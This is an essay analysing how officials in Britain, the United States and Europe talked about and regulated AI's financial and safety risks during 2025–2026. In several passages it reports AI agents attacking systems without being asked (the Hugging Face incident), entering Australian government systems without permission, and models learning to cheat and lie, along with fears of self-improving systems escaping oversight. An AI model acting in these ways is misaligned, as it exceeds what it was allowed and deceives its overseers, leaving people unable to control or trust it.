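The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned on October 8, 2025 of a "sharp market correction". Bloomberg's *BOE Says Soaring AI Valuations Risk Sharp Market Correction* (2025) reports that the committee thought AI companies' shares were particularly vulnerable if investors became less optimistic about the technology. The committee also named challenges to the Federal Reserve's independence as a risk.

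By December 2 the Bank of England was more worried about debt. It cited industry forecasts that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion in five years, with about half coming from outside the AI companies, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

Stephen Blyth, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on July 14, 2026, that he wasn't sure AI shares were a bubble, because the companies' earnings had been very strong (*Oral evidence*, 2026). But he said that prices depended on a very optimistic path for future earnings, and he called the pace of new borrowing "extraordinary". Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said at the same hearing that "everybody is currently priced to win". He reminded the MPs that the first company to dominate internet browsing was Netscape, not Google.

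On September 30 the committee said that weaknesses in different parts of the financial system had become more likely to cause trouble. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’* that the Bank of England had by then counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year. In its November report the Bank called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar.

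The Bank kept warning while chipmakers' shares nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. Irish central bankers, by contrast, had toned down their reports after the problems they warned about in the 1990s did not occur.

The Bank's officials also want AI to succeed. In June its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said that promoting responsible use of AI in finance was "in all our interests" because AI was likely to become a key source of growth (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). EconoTimes reported that in November Bailey credited AI investment with helping the British economy hold up better than expected, but in the same remarks warned of the danger to financial stability if returns disappointed (*BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

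### Lower capital requirements in the same report

The December 2025 report that warned about AI shares and debt also announced plans to let banks hold less capital. The capital benchmark would fall from 14% to 13% of banks' risk-adjusted assets, the first reduction since the 2008 crisis.

The Bank had reasons unrelated to AI. Its tests suggested that the banks could survive a doubling of unemployment and a 5% fall in GDP, and it wanted them to lend more to help the economy grow. In July Bailey added that new international rules would reduce individual banks' requirements anyway, so the benchmark should fall too.

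But Bailey also told the MPs that banks were wrong to argue, as they often do, that they could lend more if regulators demanded less capital. He said banks now earned enough to support more lending by keeping more of their profits. That is a strong argument against easing the rules to encourage lending, which was the reason the Bank gave in December for its plan.

The committee was also divided in July over a smaller change, a cut of 0.2 percentage points to the leverage ratio requirement. The ratio measures capital against total assets without adjusting for risk. Blyth said the cut might lead some institutions to lend more in financial markets. At the same hearing, he described hedge funds borrowing heavily to bet on AI shares. Bailey said the Bank would study this danger further before finalising the change.

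An MP reminded Bailey that banks had also asked for lower capital requirements before 2008. Bailey replied that memories of the crisis were fading and that the Bank wouldn't relax its standards just because people thought the danger was over. Pressure from the banks and the Bank's duty to support growth could explain its decision to cut capital requirements, even if dependence on AI played no part. But the cut leaves banks with less protection against the losses the same report described, and anyone who judged the Bank only by its warnings would miss this.

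### Are independent bodies franker?

The table sorts the main speakers by office.

| Speaker | Post | On financial risk | What else the speaker stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | White House adviser until March 2026 | A fall in AI investment could cause a recession | The cost of slowing AI |
| Hassett | White House economic adviser | A bursting bubble was not a high probability | Growth without inflation |
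| Bessent | Treasury secretary | No systemic problem | Productivity gains and "alarmism" about safety |
| Warsh | Chair of the Federal Reserve | A fall in shares could cause a slowdown | Faster innovation and possible job losses |
| Bailey | Governor of the Bank of England | Debt and high share prices threaten stability | Cyberattacks and loss of control |

Other independent institutions have mostly been as open about the risks as Warsh and Bailey. The International Monetary Fund said on October 13, 2026 that AI had helped cushion the world economy against rising energy prices. Policymakers at its meetings that week also warned of the economic damage if AI investment faltered, according to AFP's *AI’s Promise vs Peril* (2026). The European Central Bank warned about circular financing, and the Federal Reserve reported in November on technology companies' hidden commitments. Before 2008 the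 IMF largely echoed American officials' confidence in their own economy, so its openness about a boom centered on the United States is an improvement.

Independent bodies have therefore been franker about financial risk, but this may be due more to their duties than to their independence. Bailey and Bessent might well make each other's statements if they swapped jobs. The main duty of the Bank of England's committee is to identify threats to the financial system, which it reports on twice a year, while a Treasury secretary has to sell government debt and defend the president's economic record.

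Comparing American politicians with British central bankers also makes it hard to separate the effect of their office from that of their country. Britain has few large AI developers, so its officials have less to lose by criticizing the boom, although the Bank of England expects a crash to hurt Britain anyway. Comparing Bessent with Warsh is fairer because both work in Washington and Trump chose both. Warsh was only somewhat franker. He described what could go wrong, while Bessent gave his opinion of the system as it stood, and both could be right.

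Central bankers also speak on the record more often. According to 龙, the Federal Reserve tells officials not to give profit-making firms an advantage through their meetings, and advises those who set interest rates to speak where journalists are present. No such rule covers the Treasury secretary. The public record of what Treasury secretaries tell investors is therefore less complete, and nobody knows whether the unrecorded remarks are gloomier than the public ones.

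Some of the sharpest criticism in Britain came from Meg Hillier, a governing-party MP who chairs the Treasury Committee. In April 2026 she complained of the Treasury's "apparent inertia" over supervising large AI and cloud companies that banks rely on. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that she gave the Bank of England some credit for acting. By July the Treasury had nominated four companies for supervision. Like ministers, Hillier is elected, but her job is to hold the Treasury and the Bank to account, and she doesn't have to defend the growth figures. Officials' duties seem to affect what they say about AI more than whether they were elected.

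### From cyberattacks to loss of control

For much of 2026, Bailey treated the safety of advanced AI mainly as a question of cybersecurity. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, he said it might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". His *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026), dated July 9, was more measured. He wrote that models had planned and carried out attacks on their own in tests, but that this didn't show they could reliably break into well-defended targets. The models were also expensive to run, and the most powerful were available only to trusted partners. He warned that these limits might not last.

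At the July hearing he went a little further, saying AI developers had told the Bank that their models "learn to cheat and they learn to lie". But he was discussing whether a bank would be legally responsible for an AI agent that traded on its behalf, a much smaller problem than society losing control of AI.

Bailey wrote to the G20 governments at the end of August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators. His letter also concentrated on cybersecurity. The National (2026) noted that Bailey didn't directly address an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had described the incident as a "warning shot" and said that preventing similar ones would require sustained work on controlling advanced systems.

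On September 30, Bailey warned of risks well beyond finance. He wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves and that, without effective ways to intervene, this "risks reducing the ability of society to exercise meaningful oversight". *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes him calling for rigorous testing before and after companies release their models. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) describes this as his most strident call yet for more oversight of the industry. The Bank's November report cited recent incidents as evidence of how hard it is to align AI agents (make them do what people intend) and control them (stop them when they don't).

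At least one central banker, Bailey, has been frank about AI risks beyond crashes and hacking. He was more cautious about the remedy, writing that formal regulation might emerge over time but wasn't the right place to start. His caution fits the theory that officials who need investment avoid talk of new rules. It also fits a simpler explanation, that regulators need to know how to test a model before writing rules about it, and that AI law isn't a central bank's job.

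The order in which he raised these dangers also has an innocent explanation. The Bank's duties clearly cover cyberattacks on banks but not loss of control over AI. His September article followed a series of incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents entered Australian government systems without permission. He may have been franker by then because the evidence was stronger.

The Bank's officials also admitted that they had been wrong about the pace of AI. "We were surprised this Spring," Breeden said in June. When an MP asked in July what the Bank had failed to foresee, Bailey answered that the developers had been surprised as well. Officials normally avoid such admissions to protect their reputations, though an admission does much less harm when the experts made the same mistake.

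Bessent has been reassuring about financial risk and has complained of alarmism about safety, although according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026), he also accepted the case for safe development and more cooperation with China. Bailey has warned about both financial and safety risks. An official who warned freely of a crash but scoffed at safety risk would be hard to explain by economic dependence, and neither man fits that description. The difference between them is what we would expect if dependence influences a Treasury secretary more than a British central banker, but we would also expect it if Bessent were simply the more optimistic of the two.

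### What the statements leave open

A reassurance is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have given it anyway. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a Treasury secretary privately sees a serious problem. Suppose also that a secretary who sees no problem always says so, and that one who sees a problem denies it 90% of the time to avoid a panic. Hearing the denial should then lower the estimated chance that the secretary sees a problem from 20% to only about 18%.

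Routine warnings have a similar weakness. If a central bank issued a warning 90% of the time when it was seriously worried and 60% of the time when it wasn't, a warning would raise the probability that it was seriously worried from 20% to about 27%. Changes in an institution's message are better evidence. The Financial Policy Committee's statement in September that trouble had become more likely was more informative than another reminder that share prices were high would have been.

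November's fall in technology shares doesn't settle who is right either, because it was only moderate. It did little damage elsewhere, as we would expect if Bessent is right. But the Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, investors might have to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

Newspapers are also more likely to report striking remarks, so the best-known statements may not be typical. A more careful study would collect everything a group of officials said about AI over several years and have readers score each passage for optimism without knowing who said it. It would need to search for more than "artificial intelligence", because a presidential order now requires federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead. A search for the old term alone could wrongly suggest that American officials had suddenly stopped talking about AI.

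Evidence of what officials privately believe will take longer to emerge. Once the Federal Reserve releases the transcripts of its 2026 meetings, probably around 2032, researchers should be able to compare what Warsh said about AI in public with what he told his colleagues. They can expect no comparable record of Bessent's private conversations or those of the White House advisers.

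## What governments did when safety and growth pulled apart

Officials risk little by making statements about AI, but decisions are harder because some precautions would slow the companies whose spending supports growth and share prices. In September 2026 the head of one leading AI company publicly asked for such a precaution, and the American government had to respond.

### Amodei's call to slow down

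On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for improving AI models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

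He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, not to halt development, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors might be illegal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

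OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, agreed the same day. Many of their employees had already gone further. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 people who worked at AI companies had urged the government in a July letter to develop ways to control the speed of progress.

Companies usually bargain over safety rules by exaggerating the cost of complying. Here the companies were asking for restraint, so an official who refused couldn't claim to be protecting them from that cost.

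### Answers before the markets opened

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on Thursday, two days before the essay appeared. On Sunday, he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium, citing China, and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety.

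David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, instead told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He suspected that they were partly worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

In May Sacks had compared stopping AI progress to halting the American economy. If he still believed that, he had a strong reason to discourage two of the largest developers from slowing down. He may have been calling their bluff, since a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't.

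None of the three men mentioned growth or share prices in the remarks MPR News reported. They may still have had these in mind, but Trump has often taken credit for the stock market, so he had little reason to hide a wish to protect it. Trading hadn't begun, so a fall in prices can't have prompted the remarks, though the men could have expected one.

### A small fall in share prices

Shares fell first in Asia. SK Hynix lost more than 6% on Monday and Samsung more than 4%, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost at least 10%. In Europe, ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 6%, and in New York, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

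The wider American market barely moved. The S&P 500 lost 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) linked a further 0.52% loss on Tuesday to an expected rise in interest rates. By the following Monday, September 21, companies that benefit from AI were leading a rally, according to TheStreet Pro's *Tech Leads Equity Markets Higher*.

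The index fell about 1% over the two days. If all shares owned by American households had fallen that much, households would have lost about $400 billion. By Bivens's rule of two cents per dollar, they would have spent about $8 billion less, or 0.03% of GDP. Even that estimate exaggerates the effect of Amodei's essay, because oil prices and bond yields were also rising.

Investors probably didn't expect a real slowdown. The investor's model described earlier estimates that a pause would cut the S&P 500 by 19% to 36%. If investors believed that, a fall of half a percent would mean they had raised their estimate of the chance of a pause by only one to three percentage points. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that the companies had announced no moratorium on training, and that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." Trump's remarks on Sunday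 may also have reassured investors before they could trade.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on Monday morning an index of chipmakers was down almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Luria attributed the difference to hyperscalers being able to stop building and keep earning from the data centers they already had. Suppose a hyperscaler takes in $150 billion a year after running costs and spends $130 billion of it on construction and chips, leaving $20 billion. Halving that spending would leave $85 billion, even if sales stopped growing.

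A slowdown in AI development could cut construction and chip orders while supporting the share prices of some of the largest companies in American retirement funds. A president worried mainly about the S&P 500 has less to fear from it than one worried about construction jobs, and Nvidia's shareholders have more to fear than either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against slowing down at a conference, where he advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

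By Monday, Trump had added growth to his reasons. He told Americans not to "kill the golden goose" (Roytburg, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026), though he was arguing with voters who had turned against AI and data centers as well as with the companies. The same day, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, blamed a "SICK conspiracy", and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

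### Bessent and the question of liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered on September 21, when technology shares were rising again. He said on television that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield", or protection from having to pay for the harm they cause. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies "can slow down any time they want to." He held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Amodei did not ask for protection from lawsuits in any of the three steps of his plan.

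Liability can be a serious safety policy. Suppose a company worth $800 billion has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage. It can expect to pay $3 billion, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent the accident. But if the damage would be $8 trillion, the expected loss to society is $80 billion, while the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is $8 billion and it has only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Bessent's approach therefore suits the kind of attack Amodei expected within a year better than it suits the extinction Bessent was talking about.

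In the October 3 interview in which he complained of alarmism, Bessent said the country couldn't lose its lead to China. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." But Stan reported that Bessent had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in September to discuss rogue AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists and other groups for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

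Bessent seems to have believed that the danger was real and that the companies should deal with it. He would have been unlikely to raise it with a rival government if he had thought it imaginary. Trump's statements fit the definition of official optimism better, because he called the danger a hoax in the same month that his Treasury secretary was discussing it with China.

### The White House Accord

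On September 29, two weeks after Trump called AI risk a hoax, AI companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before they have agreed standards to check against.

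The table compares Amodei's three steps with what the administration had done by early December.

| Amodei's step | Likely cost to AI investment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each company | Very small | Voluntary agreement to hire outside auditors |
| Joint standards and limits on the pace of progress | Possibly large | Sacks and Bessent told companies to slow down by themselves |
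| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Possibly large | Trump rejected a safety deal with China, but Bessent planned to propose a warning system for incidents |

The administration took its strongest safety measures where they threatened investment least. Nvidia's participation suggests that the company didn't expect the commitments to reduce demand for chips. Both facts are consistent with economic dependence influencing policy, but they are equally consistent with officials doubting the danger and seeing no harm in a precaution that put little investment at risk.

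An auditor hired by a company is also a weaker check than the evaluators Amodei had in mind, who would work inside the company and report incidents. An auditor who wants next year's contract could struggle to criticize a client, just as the Office of Thrift Supervision struggled to discipline Washington Mutual.

In November Amodei asked for laws as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them, including testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The speed limit would be the best test of economic dependence, because a government can't meet it by paying for more paperwork.

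### The order against state AI laws

Growth was a more prominent reason for an earlier decision. In November 2025 Trump wrote on social media that AI investment was making the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that too much state regulation threatened it. He added that China would catch up if companies had to follow 50 sets of rules. The next month he signed an order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws.

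In the order, Trump claimed that his earlier deregulation had brought trillions of dollars of investment. This is the clearest American case of an official restricting AI rules and giving investment as a reason. It shows his priorities, but a president can put growth first without underestimating the danger. He also had the practical argument that a company selling the same model everywhere would find 50 different laws expensive to follow.

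Senators also had the economy to worry about, but in July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. They may have been defending their states' right to make laws more than AI safety, but fear of losing AI investment wasn't enough to persuade them to keep the ban.

### The threat to payment systems

According to Mueller, the banks that warned Bessent about payment systems in the spring of 2026 feared an outage that would stop them from sending money. In early 2026 Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, moved about $4.6 trillion each business day. A one-day outage would delay payments worth roughly a seventh of annual US GDP.

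Bessent's response to the banks shows that an economic stake can make an official pay attention to a safety risk. However, his stake was in the payment system, which AI threatened, not in AI investment. A finance minister in a country with no AI industry would have had the same reason to worry.

The two kinds of stake lead to different predictions. Officials should act quickly when AI endangers something valuable they are already responsible for, such as payments, power grids or hospitals. They should act more slowly when the main potential victim is the public at large and the precaution would reduce AI investment. The brief ban on two of Anthropic's models in June, over cybersecurity, fits the first prediction, and the administration's response to Amodei in September fits the second. But that is only one example of each, and the June ban was also much cheaper than a general slowdown would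 have been.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California passed an AI safety law even though it is among the states most economically dependent on AI. Its budget relies on taxes from technology shares, and several leading AI companies are based there. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

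A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill that would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue companies over catastrophic harm. AI investment grew a great deal between the two decisions, so a governor worried about losing it should have been less willing to sign the second bill. He signed it, but it required much less. Perhaps dependence on AI investment weakened the law without preventing it. Newsom may instead have been following the advice of an expert group he convened after the veto, which had recommended starting with transparency.

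New York's tax revenue depends heavily on Wall Street, and therefore on share prices. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers.

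Illinois has much less technology wealth than California, and its law is stricter in one respect. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

That order fits the idea that dependence weakens laws, but Illinois also acted last, in July 2026, when models were more capable and lawmakers could copy what had worked elsewhere. AI companies would find it hard to punish any of these states by leaving, because the laws apply to companies that offer their models to the state's residents. Moving an office from San Francisco to Texas wouldn't help much. This makes state AI laws easier to pass than a tax on data centers, which a company can avoid by building somewhere else.

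### Delays in Europe and Britain

The European Union moved to delay some of its AI rules, even though it has few large AI developers and its officials should have been freer to regulate. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is much broader than any American law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The European Parliament and the member governments both backed fixed start dates, and their negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Under it, most high-risk rules would start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices would start in August 2028.

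The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. It also wanted to cut costs for European businesses. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause.

The delay is poor evidence of optimism about catastrophic AI risk, because it left the rules for the most capable general-purpose models in place. Developers of those models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Europe has a stake in the boom, as the fall in ASML's shares showed, but the rules it postponed matter more to banks and employers than to people worried about losing control of AI.

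Britain's Labour government, which took office in July 2024, promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but by the spring of 2026 it had still not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. But ministers later said they wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

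Britain depends on AI investment much less than the United States does, but its government badly wants more of it. In September 2025 it celebrated promises of £31 billion from American technology companies. Politicians can go to great lengths to win a factory that hasn't been built, as Brandenburg's economy minister did for Tesla. A comparison based only on current AI spending would miss the influence of hoped-for investment. But counting such hopes as dependence requires measuring them beforehand, because almost every government hopes for some investment.

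Britain also has one of the best-funded government teams for testing advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Its funding counts against the theory that governments with the most at stake spend the most on early warning, and shows that a government can take a risk seriously and still avoid legislating on it.

### Voters who dislike data centers

American politicians also faced opposing pressure from a backlash against AI. Trump called the backlash a Democratic hoax, but *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites polling from that week in which 47% of Republicans opposed data centers. Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, were campaigning against AI. In Minneapolis, a developer withdrew a plan to turn a former newspaper printing plant into a data center the day before Amodei's essay appeared.

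People who object to a data center often care about electricity bills, water or noise, so a politician could win their votes by blocking one without having any particular view on AI safety. If Congress passed a strict law after an angry election campaign, that wouldn't prove legislators had become more realistic about the risk.

Trump was still defending AI seven weeks before the midterm elections, and he defended it again just after them. *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026) reports that in November he praised the "riches" AI was bringing, amid growing local opposition. If he had cared only about the next vote, he might have attacked the data centers. He may have been following Sacks's advice that growth is popular even if AI isn't, or he may have meant what he said.

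### Where other explanations fit better

Trump, Johnson and Bessent all gave rivalry with China as a reason, so it fits their words better than economic dependence does. But rivalry doesn't easily explain Sacks's "go ahead" or Bessent's "they should slow down," because China would catch up just as quickly if the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily as it would if Congress ordered them to. Economic dependence doesn't easily explain these remarks either, because a voluntary slowdown would also reduce spending.

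A dislike of regulation avoids this difficulty, because an official who objects to government orders can consistently tell companies to do whatever they think is right. It also explains the order against state laws and why the Accord was voluntary. It doesn't explain why the same administration barred Anthropic's models in June, which was a much heavier use of government power than a reporting rule.

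Another possibility is that officials wanted to avoid blame. If the government orders a slowdown and shares fall, voters will blame the government. If the companies slow down on their own, the government can blame them. If an accident happens first, it can say it told them to be careful. This is a narrow form of economic dependence, in which officials worry less about the losses than about who is blamed for them. It fits Bessent's refusal to "absolve" the companies.

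Lobbying by the AI developers is a poor explanation for what happened in September, because Trump turned down what the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for. His position was closer to that of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them. Lobbying better explains the campaign against state laws. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to oppose politicians who supported such laws, but several states passed them anyway. The officials' own shareholdings explain even less here, since Sacks would have put any AI shares he owned at risk by inviting the leading developers to slow down.

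Trump's hostility to Anthropic is a better explanation for his tone. In February 2026, he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their military use. In September, he wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). But this hostility can't fully explain his tone, because he also rejected the idea when Altman and Musk supported it.

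People with no stake in share prices distrusted Amodei too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might help the company already ahead. But Karpf concluded that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves, nearly the opposite of what Bessent and Sacks wanted. Distrust of the companies is a good reason to check their claims independently rather than leave safety to them.

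If Trump sincerely doubted that AI was dangerous, that would explain his remarks on September 10 and 13, before the markets had moved. It would explain the Accord less well, unless he saw it as a harmless gesture. Economic dependence can't explain his change of position either, since the economy relied on AI about as much on September 29 as on September 14. Pressure from voters, the companies or Bessent could have changed in those two weeks.

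### What so few cases can support

California relies heavily on technology wealth and still passed an AI safety law, so dependence doesn't always prevent regulation. It isn't the only obstacle either, since Britain relies on that wealth much less and had no such law by the spring of 2026.

Comparing a few governments can't reveal a moderate effect of economic dependence on AI. Suppose that a government with little dependence has a 70% chance of passing a safety law within a few years and a heavily dependent one has a 50% chance, which would be an important difference. If we compare three governments of each kind, the dependent group will have passed fewer laws only about 54% of the time. If dependence makes no difference and every government has a 60% chance, the dependent group will still have passed fewer about 34% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that dependence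 matters should therefore raise that estimate to only about 62% after seeing the dependent group pass fewer laws.

Governments do not always decide independently. British ministers reportedly waited to see what Washington would do, and Governor Hochul had New York's bill rewritten to resemble California's.
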